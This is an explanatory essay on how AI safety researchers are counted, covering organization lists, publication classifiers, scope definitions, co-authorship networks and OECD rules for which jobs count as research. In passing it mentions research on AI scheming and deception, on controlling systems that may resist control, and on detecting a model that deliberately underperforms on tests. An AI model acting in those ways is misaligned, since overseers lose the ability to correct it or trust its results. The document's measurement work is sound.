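# Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and who is left out of the counts

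## What the published counts measure and why they disagree

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Most counts divide it into technical AI safety and AI governance. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on testing, understanding and securing them. AI governance, often counted as "non-technical" work, is research and policy work on the rules, institutions and incentives under which people build and use AI. Nobody keeps a register of the people who do either kind of work. They have no common licence or degree, and many work in university departments or companies that mainly do something else. There are only a handful of estimates, and they differ widely.

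Stephen McAleese estimated in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents, a unit that adds up shares of working time. Three years later, his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the field at about 1,100. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that four companies had 373 people working full time on safety, in a column that Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. Most of the spread arises because McAleese's figures are amounts of labour, Olson's is a number of people and ETO's is a number of documents. The rest is disagreement,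 and its sources are easiest to see in McAleese's two estimates because he published his tables.

### How McAleese built his estimates

In 2022 McAleese set out to estimate the field's research capacity. He defined AI safety as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and excluded problems such as biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars. He counted anyone doing this work as a researcher, including engineers and analysts. He then listed organizations and estimated the number of researchers at each. Where he could, he took the number from a web page naming the staff. Otherwise he asked people who worked there, counted the names on the organization's safety papers and posts, or used LinkedIn's figures for company size, which he trusted least.

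He also gave each row a lower and an upper bound. For DeepMind, he estimated 20 researchers, with bounds of 5 and 60. The rows add up to 363 researchers, 277 technical and 86 non-technical, and he rounded those two figures up to 300 and 100. He got his overall range, 140 to 761, by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. That range is too wide if his errors were independent, since he is unlikely to have guessed too low on every row. But it also makes no allowance for organizations he didn't list, and in that respect it is too narrow.

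The largest row in the technical table is "Other", with 80 people, more than a quarter of the technical total. McAleese first counted everyone who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on aligning AI with human intentions, but a reader pointed out that most of its prominent authors already worked for organizations in the table. So he went through six months of authors by hand and kept only those he had not counted elsewhere: independent researchers, students, and people in training programmes.

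For 2025, McAleese used a longer list of organizations. He found them by searching the web, partly with Google's AI research tool Gemini Deep Research, and then visited their websites himself. He told a reader that he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and that the final figure for each organization was "an intuitive guess". His first version had 620 active technical FTEs (full-time equivalents) at 68 organizations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. A corrected version has 604 technical FTEs at 67 organizations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. Both versions round to the usually quoted figures of 600 and 500.

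In 2022 McAleese found that the number of technical organizations had grown by about 14% a year and the number of technical researchers by about 28%. In 2025 the corresponding rates were 24% and 21%, with about 30% for non-technical work. The lower rate for technical researchers doesn't necessarily mean that their growth had slowed, because McAleese had no staff numbers for past years and estimated them from founding dates differently each time. The 2022 model assumed that each organization grew in a straight line from its founding to its present size, while the 2025 model assumed that it had its present size from the start, which puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. That assumption raises the early counts and so lowers the growth rate. When a reader who remembered the field in 2015 objected that it then had at most 30 people, not the 50 or so in the model, McAleese agreed that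 his figure was too high and attributed it to this assumption. His two technical totals, 277 and 604, imply growth of about 30% a year, but part of that comes from the longer list of organizations in 2025.

The non-technical total rose almost sixfold in the same three years, and here much of the rise probably came from a change in what McAleese counted. He listed 4 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A researcher at the centre replied that its work ranges over AI ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on the governance of the most advanced AI. That would be about six people, so by this narrower count the centre had hardly grown.

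The main criticism came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He thought McAleese had counted the people working at AI safety organizations, which is useful but different from counting the people working on AI safety. Many academics do safety research, some of them nearly full time, without calling their group a safety group. Some staff at safety organizations do other work, but he expected the count to miss more people than it wrongly included. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese had listed 10.

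McAleese accepted the point and replied that he was using the number of people at AI safety organizations as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends part of the week on ordinary benchmarks and part on new alignment methods, whom his count would miss. The proxy can still track growth if people at the organizations he counts remain a constant share of the field. But McAleese has said elsewhere that he suspects academic safety research is growing faster than the new organizations. If so, that share is falling, and his growth rates are too low as well as his totals.

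### The terms of a count

Survey statisticians have terms for what went wrong at Berkeley and at Cambridge, and an example from outside AI makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a town council wants to know how many residents run for exercise. Those residents are the *target population*, the people a count should describe. The council has to define this group before counting begins, for instance by deciding whether a weekly jog is enough. It has no list of runners, so it uses the membership roll of the local running club. The roll is the *sampling frame*, the list or source from which the counter finds people.

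If a town's runners are counted from a running club's membership list, the list is the frame and the town's runners are the target population. A woman who runs alone and has never joined the club is missing from the list. This is *undercoverage*, when the frame misses people in the target population. A man who gave up running after a knee operation but still pays his dues is on the list. This is *overcoverage*, when the frame includes people who are not in the target population. The two errors shift the total in opposite directions, so the total can be right by luck even when the list is wrong. That may not matter to someone who only wants the total, but it matters to someone who wants to write to the runners or know how old they are.

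The remaining two terms are units for counting people. A *head count* counts each person as one, however little they work, while *full-time equivalents* (FTEs) add up their shares of a full working week. A café that employs four students for ten hours a week each has a head count of four but, on a forty-hour week, only one FTE. McAleese used FTEs, and gave the example of two people who each work 20 hours a week and together count as one researcher. He also wrote that he was counting only people who work on safety full time. The two statements do not quite fit together, so a reader cannot tell whether a professor who spends one day a week on safety adds a fifth of a researcher to the total or nothing.

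### Four frames, and how a person gets into each

Almost everyone who counts AI safety researchers starts from one of four sources.

McAleese used *organization lists*. This method counts people only if someone else judges that their employer belongs on the list and that they, or some fraction of the staff, work on safety. It omits people with no employer unless the counter adds them by hand, as McAleese did in his "Other" row. The list can also be incomplete. A reader of McAleese's 2022 post looked through AI Watch, a public database of people and organizations in the field, and reported that it lacked several well-known researchers and, as far as he could tell, four prominent organizations.

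*Publication databases* include people who have written a relevant paper. ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety-related articles from a corpus of hundreds of millions, and it warns that the model sometimes selects articles that do not belong. ETO considers only articles with English titles and abstracts, and its data leave out unpublished research. Counting people from these articles takes further steps, because one author may write many papers, one paper may have many authors, and two authors may share a name. The database also keeps people who have left the field, such as a student who wrote one safety paper in 2019 and then went into banking. Locations can be out of date too. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which draws on a related Georgetown dataset, assigns authors to the country of the institution where they worked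 when the article came out. It counts an article once for every country among its authors, so the country totals add up to more than the actual number of articles.

*Online profiles* were the main source for the count of 373 company staff. When the companies would not give Olson their numbers, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for her. The count therefore depends on people's work being described in public, whether by themselves, a colleague or a journalist. Job titles at AI companies, such as "member of technical staff", often reveal little, so Glass.ai searched broadly and included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. This method can include people whom a stricter definition would exclude and miss employees with empty profiles.

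*Community surveys* are opt-in questionnaires that organizers spread through the forums, mailing lists and events of the AI safety community or of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Nobody knows how many people see the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated, and researchers who have never heard of the community have no chance of being counted. Even so, the community alone can yield a large number. One of the older figures McAleese collected is 450 people working on AI safety, out of about 2,000 "highly engaged" members of effective altruism in 2021. That is more than his own total of 363 for the whole field a year later, although his total is in full-time equivalents rather than people.

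*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) shows how much the choice of source matters, because one person applied the same rules to three sources. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, wanted to count the FTEs working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. For technical research, AI Watch gave a mean of 196 FTEs. McAleese's 2022 table, slightly rearranged, gave 267. An approach adapted from an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, which assigned a share of academic computer science and other academic work to the field, gave 580. The highest figure is about three times the lowest, a difference as large as four years of growth at McAleese's rate of 28% a year.

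The author then took the geometric mean of the three estimates, getting about 312 technical FTEs, and did the same for governance and strategy, getting about 107. The published answer was "around 400", with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. Averaging makes sense when estimates miss the same target at random, but it is harder to defend when one source includes a group of academics that the others mostly leave out. If those academics belong to the target population, the two lower figures are too low for a known reason, and averaging carries part of that error into the result.

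### What people use the counts for

Whether they belong depends on what the number is for. McAleese explained at the start of the 2022 post that he wanted to show how neglected the problem is, because one additional person can achieve more when fewer people work on it. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by 80,000 Hours, makes the same argument with an updated figure of "only a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. A count for this purpose has to include everyone whose work reduces the problem, whatever they call it, and undercoverage always helps the argument by making the field look emptier. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours estimate complained that it left out many researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from the work it included, and that this risked giving them the message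 that they did not count. Precision hardly matters for this purpose. The estimate's author had spent about two days on it and thought that correcting it from 300 to 400 would change few decisions, since a field of either size was tiny.

A funder deciding whether to pay for another training programme needs separate headcounts of people ready for a first job and people senior enough to supervise them. A full-time-equivalent total would not help her, because it could combine a half-time supervisor and a half-time student into one researcher. 80,000 Hours left out people who were still acquiring skills for a safety career. That is sensible for judging how neglected the field is, but the funder needs to count those people because they are the ones she would train.

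Others want to describe the field's composition by country, discipline or gender, and they can tolerate an inaccurate total. A frame that finds half of the researchers in every country still gets the national shares right, although its total is wrong by half. But if it finds every American and nobody who publishes only in Chinese, the shares will be badly off, even if the total is tolerable. People who count the much larger AI workforce must also choose which population to measure. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a 2026 report from the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, criticizes existing measures for often lumping together AI-related roles with very different skill requirements, and covers only jobs in AI development.

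The counter therefore first decides what the count is for, and the other decisions follow in an order that is hard to reverse. The counter next needs a scope definition, a written rule for which research topics are AI safety. The counter then decides which jobs count as research, and after that how much a part-time researcher, a student or a professor with one safety project adds to the total. These choices fix the target population, which has to be settled before anyone can ask whom a frame, the list used for the count, leaves out. The usual frames probably omit academics outside safety organizations, company staff who do not publish, government employees, and researchers in China and elsewhere who publish in languages other than English. The counter can then compare the names with those in a second source and estimate how many people are missing from both.

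## Deciding which research is safety research

Anyone defining AI safety research has to decide cases on which informed people disagree. Some people consider research on keeping a tumour detector accurate after a hospital buys a new scanner to be AI safety, while others call it ordinary engineering. People also disagree about whether a study of biased loan decisions belongs to safety or ethics. No journal or professional body has the authority to rule on such cases, so everyone who measures the field's size writes their own rule.

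### How ETO wrote and applied its rule

ETO's Research Almanac, a public site with statistics on AI research, counts work as safety research if it focuses on ensuring that AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". The rule mentions real-world conditions because a system that does well in the laboratory can do badly in use, where it meets data unlike its training data or inputs that someone has designed to fool it.

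Annotators could interpret almost every word of that sentence differently, so ETO explains how to read it. "Focus" means the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article is not enough. The connection to safe deployment also has to be direct. An article arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory for AI developers probably doesn't count, while one on making a system follow utilitarian values probably does. Developers often don't state what they intend, so ETO assumes they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. This assumption helps bring discrimination into scope, because the designers of a credit-scoring system presumably don't want it to break the law, which makes illegal discrimination a failure of the system.

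ETO usually counts work on robustness (whether a system copes with noisy, unfamiliar or hostile inputs), explainability, undesired bias, alignment with human values and intentions, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It usually leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, theoretical arguments about what fairness is, research agendas, and studies of the research field itself. Policy research is less likely to qualify, even when it discusses safety, because it usually concerns AI developers' incentives rather than their methods. If an article's subject is unclear, ETO assumes it doesn't count.

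ETO calls this definition broad by design, and it includes an engineer who makes an image classifier work in fog, even one with no interest in existential risk. But it leaves out some work that narrower definitions include. McAleese's 500 non-technical FTEs work largely on governance, and much of their writing probably wouldn't qualify. The definition also excludes research agendas, which might rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues set out much of the field's early technical agenda.

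ETO identifies safety articles with a model built to reproduce the judgments of people applying this rule. CSET staff first labelled articles by hand as safety or not, revising the definition over several rounds. ETO then split these articles, along with unlabelled ones, into development, training and validation sets. It labelled the training set using *labelling functions*, simple rules for guessing whether an article belongs, rather than by hand. One such rule might mark an article as safety if its abstract contains the words "distribution shift". Others used clues such as the year of publication, and Snorkel Flow, a data-labelling platform, suggested some more. ETO first tested the rules on the development set and kept those that performed well enough. It then trained a classifier on the resulting imperfect labels, evaluated it on the validation set, and ran it on all the English-language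 AI articles in its corpus.

"Well enough" meant a precision of at least 74%. *Precision* is the share of the articles a rule selects that belong in the category, and *recall* is the share of the articles in the category that the rule selects. The 74% is a minimum for single labelling functions, not the precision of the finished classifier. Correcting a classifier's total requires both figures for the classifier itself, because the true number is roughly the number of flagged articles times precision, divided by recall. Suppose a classifier flags 50,000 articles with 80% precision and 60% recall. Then 40,000 of them are safety articles, and the true total is about 67,000. With 60% precision and 80% recall, the same 50,000 flags would give a true total of 37,500. ETO uses the same classifiers to label works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, according to ETO's *Documentation* for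 that product, so an outsider can estimate both figures by checking a sample of flagged and unflagged works there by hand.

### A narrower rule at ten conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, uses a narrower definition of safety research. Silva collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover AI ethics. A language model sorted each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. The safety class covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Silva chose this definition because frontier AI companies use a similar one in their policies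 on when they must act on a risk.

This rule can put similar techniques in different classes. Work on hostile inputs counts as safety when the target is a large language model and as reliability when it is a narrow vision model. Training methods that protect privacy count as ethics, but attacks that extract training data from a language model count as safety. Research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models, for instance through red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

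The first pass used a broad standard and kept 3,172 candidate safety papers. A second model then removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, which left 2,182. The same two steps left 4,226 ethics papers. Counting these as safety research would raise the total from 2,182 to 6,408, a factor of 2.9, and the share of papers at the ten conferences from 3.1% to 9.2%.

In 2020 there were 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers, so including ethics makes the field ten times as large. In 2025 there were 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers, so including ethics does not quite double it. Over those five years, safety papers alone grew 38-fold, while the two together grew about sevenfold. Growth rates, like totals, should therefore be reported with the definition of the field they use.

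The narrow class could be narrower still. Interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs), red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of it. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk or controlling AI systems that may resist control. Someone who counted only research aimed directly at catastrophe would find very few papers at these conferences, though much of that research may appear in the workshops, preprints and company reports that Silva left out.

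### How much of the gap comes from the definition

ETO's country figures imply a far larger total. ETO lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organization and puts their share at 21%, which makes about 56,000 articles in all (55,000 to 58,000, allowing for rounding). With 2025 removed to make the periods similar, Silva's data contain 900 safety papers and 3,013 ethics papers out of 49,130. ETO's total is about 62 times Silva's 900 safety papers, although it also covers 2019, which Silva's data do not.

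Changing the definition of safety research could not close that gap. Even if every paper the ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2024 counted as safety research, the total would be only 49,130. The rest of the gap has to come from differences in which papers each count covers. ETO had earlier estimated that its 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 made up about 2% of all AI research, which implies more than two million AI articles in total.

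The gap can be roughly split into two factors, one for the definition and one for the corpus. Adding ethics to the narrow class raises the total from 900 to 3,913, a factor of about 4 for the definition. The remaining factor of about 14, from 3,913 to 56,000, represents the journals and other conferences that Silva didn't search. The first factor is crude because ETO leaves out most privacy research, which Silva puts under ethics, and includes robustness and explainability, which Silva mostly puts in the reliability class. But ETO's definition would have to admit about 7,100 of the conference papers, or 14%, to matter as much as the corpus, and safety and ethics together make up 8%. The corpus probably accounts for more of the gap, though the two factors would be equal if the reliability class were large enough.

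Silva also compared definitions on the same papers, so that differences between corpora could not explain the results. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had classified papers from overlapping conferences using a broader definition of safety that includes robustness. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers they had called safety. Under Silva's narrower rule, only 27% of these were still safety, while 31% became reliability, 32% general machine learning and 10% ethics. Some of this loss may be classification error. The two classifications agreed much more on ethics, where 81% of the matched papers kept their label. Silva thinks the papers moved to general machine learning use safety words in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning.

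### The case for a broad scope and the case for a narrow one

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend one of the broadest definitions, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Work on bias or surveillance counts just as work on bioterrorism does. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that in practice researchers often treat the field as being about catastrophes from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering.

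Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, whatever people now mean by the term. They set two tests. The concept should explain what the familiar safety topics have in common, and using it should help reduce harm. On the first test, philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power has no obvious connection to statistical work on detecting abnormal inputs, but an aim of preventing harm would connect them. Defining safety as a kind of engineering would exclude the philosophy, along with proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. The second test matters because a field's boundaries affect which projects receive priority and whom policymakers consult, so people may overlook research that could reduce harm if they don't regard it as safety research.

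They also answer the objection that their rule counts everything as safety research. It excludes, for example, research on who may legitimately exercise power through AI, and work on explaining decisions to people simply because they are owed an explanation. The word "aims" is a harder problem for anyone using the rule to count. Two papers may describe the same technique for handling noisy images, one to prevent accidents and the other to improve a benchmark score, and an abstract may not make clear which is which. A count also depends on different people applying the rule in the same way, which neither of the two philosophical tests addresses.

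Silva objects more sharply to a narrow scope, arguing that under it some people's suffering counts as a catastrophe and other people's only as bias. Silva draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as the human being in general. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

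Silva classifies most work on social bias as ethics and acknowledges that this partly explains the figures on race. The vocabulary of the 254 papers that focus on race is better evidence, because Silva's model recorded it separately from each paper's class. Only 3 of them describe the racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the 254 found that toxicity classifiers, methods for removing toxic language and even alignment training harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. A narrow scope can count a paper that builds such a safeguard as safety and a paper on the people it fails as ethics, which is awkward even for someone who cares only about whether safeguards work.

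Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, argues for separate names because preventing extinction and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are different problems. He told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Albergotti agreed and compared the field with the American agency for workplace safety, which would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the word in order to end work against extinction, but he offered no evidence. By contrast, Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had worked with a broad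 idea of safety from the beginning, and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, examine how the meaning of "safe" has changed. *Concept creep* is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant deliberate and repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one, and now covers adults at work and people online. Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the study of risk in engineered systems such as aircraft and power stations, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They find that the word has since spread to new kinds of harm, and to milder ones such as damage to emotional wellbeing.

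Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as concept creep along with systemic injustice. Their starting point therefore doesn't support a boundary that keeps extinction in and biased lending out, although readers sometimes take concept creep as an argument for the narrow side. They are less convincing about extinction than about injustice, because the death of everyone is plainly harm to human health. They answer partly that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and meaning. They don't say whether the widening has been good or bad overall. They warn that the word "safety" could become useless if everything is a safety issue, but they also see a benefit, since a wider concept obliges people to specify which harms they mean.

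Yudkowsky gives a reason to keep two problems apart, and a count can do this without settling which of them should be called "safety". If the people counting label every paper by topic, a reader who worries about extinction can add up one set of topics and a reader who agrees with Harding and Kirk-Giannini can add up nearly all of them, which neither could do from a single total.

### People who work in both

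Separate totals for safety and ethics raise a further problem, because some people belong in both. Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to find out how much the two groups write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. They searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which narrowed the set to 11,831 papers. When they tested the keywords on papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether each remaining paper was about either subject. This left 6,442 papers, with 20,690 authors.

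Roytburg and Miller then labelled each paper by its matching keywords. A paper was "pure safety" if all of them came from the safety list and "pure ethics" if all came from the ethics list. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labelled authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers.

To build the network, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one community. Of the collaborations that involve a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author. The corresponding figure for ethics authors is 68.2%. If people in two groups of roughly equal size paired up at random, about half of their links would be within their own group, so these authors show a strong preference for their own side.

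The three percentages also leave no room for a third group. If 100 links between safety authors are 73.5% of all links involving a safety author, about 36 links cross the divide. If those 36 are 31.8% of all links involving an ethics author, about 77 links are between ethics authors. Then 177 of the 213 links stay within one side, which matches the reported 83.1%. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, are labeled "mixed". Roytburg and Miller seem either to have set these authors aside or to have assigned each to one side. Either way, the 83.1% doesn't describe how people who work in both areas collaborate.

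Roytburg and Miller's claim about a few bridging authors needs more caution. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of these chains and the best-connected 5% on 88.1%. (In the abstract, they attribute the bridging to 5% of *papers*, and they kept that wording in the July 2026 version, but the results table measures authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. A few prolific people connect this network regardless of what anyone works on, so the concentration reveals little about the divide between safety and ethics.

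The distances between authors give a similarly mixed result. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, so there is some real separation. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected this closely, and the typical ethics author in this network is slightly closer to safety authors than to other ethics authors.

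The share of authors who deliberately work in both areas is probably lower than the 51% classed as mixed. Only about 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed, and each further paper is another chance to match a keyword from the other list. The ethics list includes "misinformation" and "hate speech", which an alignment paper could easily mention. Among the 4,564 authors, including the mixed group raises the number of safety researchers from 1,233 to 3,561 and the number of ethics researchers from 1,003 to 3,331. Adding the two larger figures gives 6,892, which counts the 2,328 mixed authors twice.

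Some counters classify papers by where they come from instead of reading them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, took their 1,770 ethics papers from two ethics conferences. They found no conference devoted to safety, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and the output of 35 laboratories and other individual researchers. This rule is easy to apply, but it separates people by employer or venue even when they work on overlapping subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both sets of papers. The rule also misses many papers, since about two-thirds of the ethics papers in Silva's data appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences.

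### Writing a rule and testing it

Someone counting safety research can begin as ETO did, with a one-sentence rule and an explanation of its main words. The rule should specify whether safety has to be a paper's main subject or only one of its goals, whether the labeller reads the abstract or the whole paper, and how to handle unclear cases.

Next comes a list of borderline topics with a decision on each. The table shows how three existing rules treat six of them.

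| Topic | ETO | Silva | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a language model works internally | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Robustness of a narrow image classifier | Safety | Reliability | Safety |
| Social bias in a language model | Safety | Usually ethics | Ethics |
| Training methods that protect privacy | Usually out | Ethics | Ethics |
| Philosophical work on what fairness is | Usually out | Ethics | Ethics |
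| Public policy on AI | Usually out | Safety or ethics | Mostly ethics |

Two people then label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. A simple random sample works badly because safety papers are rare. At Silva's ten conferences, 200 random papers would contain about six. Silva instead drew 100 papers from each of the four classes and weighted the results, so that each paper in the safety sample stood for about 32 in the corpus. The sample must also include papers that the first pass rejected. Silva's first pass rejected about 61,000 papers, and if one in a hundred of those were about safety, the count would have missed about 600, more than a quarter of the number it found.

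The percentage of papers on which two labellers agree can be misleading. If 3% of papers are about safety, two people who each pick 3% at random will still agree on about 94% of papers, because they both reject nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they agree on everything. When Silva had a second model repeat the decision on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46, which implies chance agreement of about 72%. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. Silva also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, at 0.79. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for two annotators who agreed on 111 of 120 papers, but 111 divided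 by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure appears to be plain agreement, and the real kappa would be lower.

If agreement is poor, the two labellers review the papers they disagreed on, rewrite the rule where it was unclear, and test it on a fresh sample, because they have already discussed answers from the old one.

Finally, the person counting reports a narrow total and a broad one, and lists the topics included only in the broad one. Silva's data would give 2,182 papers for safety alone and 6,408 with ethics. Silva plans to release the labels, including the reliability class, so that readers can calculate a total using their own definition.

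## Deciding which jobs count as research

A press officer at an alignment laboratory may spend her whole week on AI safety, but few people would call her a researcher. Anyone counting researchers therefore needs a rule for which jobs count, as well as which topics. Government statisticians have needed such a rule for decades, because they count researchers in every field. Their international standard for measuring research and development (R&D) is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, drew up the first version with national experts in Frascati, Italy, in 1963.

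### How the OECD defines a researcher

The OECD defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". It separates them from technicians, who carry out scientific and technical tasks such as running experiments, normally under a researcher's supervision. It also separates them from supporting staff, such as the secretaries and administrators who serve a particular project. These three groups make up *R&D personnel*, which excludes anyone whose help is indirect, such as canteen workers and security guards. For example, an accountant who works for a single research team is supporting staff, but one in the central accounts office who handles several teams' budgets isn't R&D personnel.

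The OECD classifies people as researchers, technicians or supporting staff by the work they do, and warns statisticians not to rely only on job titles, degrees, seniority or type of contract. A person whose title is researcher but who spends a project running a colleague's tests is a technician on that project, and a technician who never went to university may do a researcher's work. Managers who plan the scientific side of a project count as researchers, but those who manage its money and staffing count as supporting staff.

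The project also has to be R&D. In the manual's second chapter, *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), the OECD sets five conditions. The work must aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and lead to results that other people could use or reproduce. A company can meet the last condition without publishing, as long as it records the results for its own researchers. The social sciences and humanities qualify on the same terms as the natural sciences, so both a study of how to license AI developers and an experiment on a language model can be research.

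### Six hard cases

An engineer who builds tools for evaluating AI models (testing what they can do and how they behave) may be doing research on some tasks and not on others. The OECD doesn't count standard testing and benchmarking as R&D, but it does count devising a new or much better way of testing. It counts a software project as R&D only if the project depends on a scientific or technological advance and tries to resolve an uncertainty. If nobody knows how to tell whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, an engineer who designs a method for finding out is doing research, but not when she later adds a new model to the finished test or fixes the page that displays the results.

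The engineer probably spends much of her time on something in between, such as writing the code for a colleague's experiment. The OECD lists preparing computer programs among the tasks of technicians and developing software among those of researchers, so she could be either. In a draft supplement to the manual, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), the OECD observes that a significant part of the R&D workforce develops software, and asks statisticians to reconsider how they divide developers between researchers and technicians. It also wants companies to keep records that separate R&D from the rest of a software project. An outsider counting AI safety researchers won't have such records, but can instead ask whether the engineer helps decide what to measure and how. McAleese avoided the question in 2022 by counting engineers as researchers, which makes his total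 closer to a count of R&D personnel.

A policy analyst can do both research and other work in the same week. The OECD doesn't count work that closely supports policymaking, such as policy advice and dealing with the media, as research, but it does count studies that give decision-makers a thorough knowledge of some social, economic or natural phenomenon. An analyst who interviews employees of AI companies to learn why they don't report accidents is doing research, but she is giving advice when she uses her findings to draft an amendment for a legislator. Many think-tank papers are hard to classify, and the OECD sees a significant risk of people presenting consultancy as R&D. It suggests looking at the expertise of those involved, how they record what they learn, and how they check the quality of their questions and methods.

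The OECD explicitly excludes raising, managing and distributing research grants from R&D, so a grantmaker's work doesn't count as research. A campaigner's work doesn't count either, because it is a form of public relations. Commissioning an opinion poll for the campaign wouldn't change that, since the OECD also excludes market surveys and routine data collection.

Training is not R&D either, although developing a new method of training can be. A manager who handles admissions and housing for a training programme is therefore not a researcher. But some programme managers also help participants choose their experiments and interpret the results, and they have a good claim to be researchers under the OECD's rule for managers who plan scientific work. Drafting a technical standard for AI can also include both research and other work. Maintaining a standard, or turning agreed practice into clauses,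 is not research. But if the committee wants to limit how often a model may give dangerous advice, someone has to find out how to measure that reliably, and a drafter who does so is a researcher during that work.

Excluding a job from the count of researchers is not a judgement of how much it matters. A grantmaker may reduce the risk from AI more than any single researcher she funds, and a count of everyone working on the problem can list her under a heading other than research.

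### What "governance researchers" can mean

McAleese labeled every organization in his 2025 table of non-technical organizations, so we can see how much the total depends on which jobs are counted. The table below breaks down the 489 FTEs in his first version by label.

| McAleese's label | Organizations | FTEs | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | European AI Office (50) |
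| Research | 17 | 161 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | Pause AI (20) |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | Epoch AI (20) |
| Whistleblower support and watchdog | 2 | 6 | AI Whistleblower Initiative (5) |

A reader could take three different counts of governance researchers from the same source. Counting only the FTEs labelled "research" gives 161. Adding the 223 labelled "governance", on the grounds that governance is the subject, gives 384. Counting the whole non-technical table as governance research gives 489, about three times the lowest figure.

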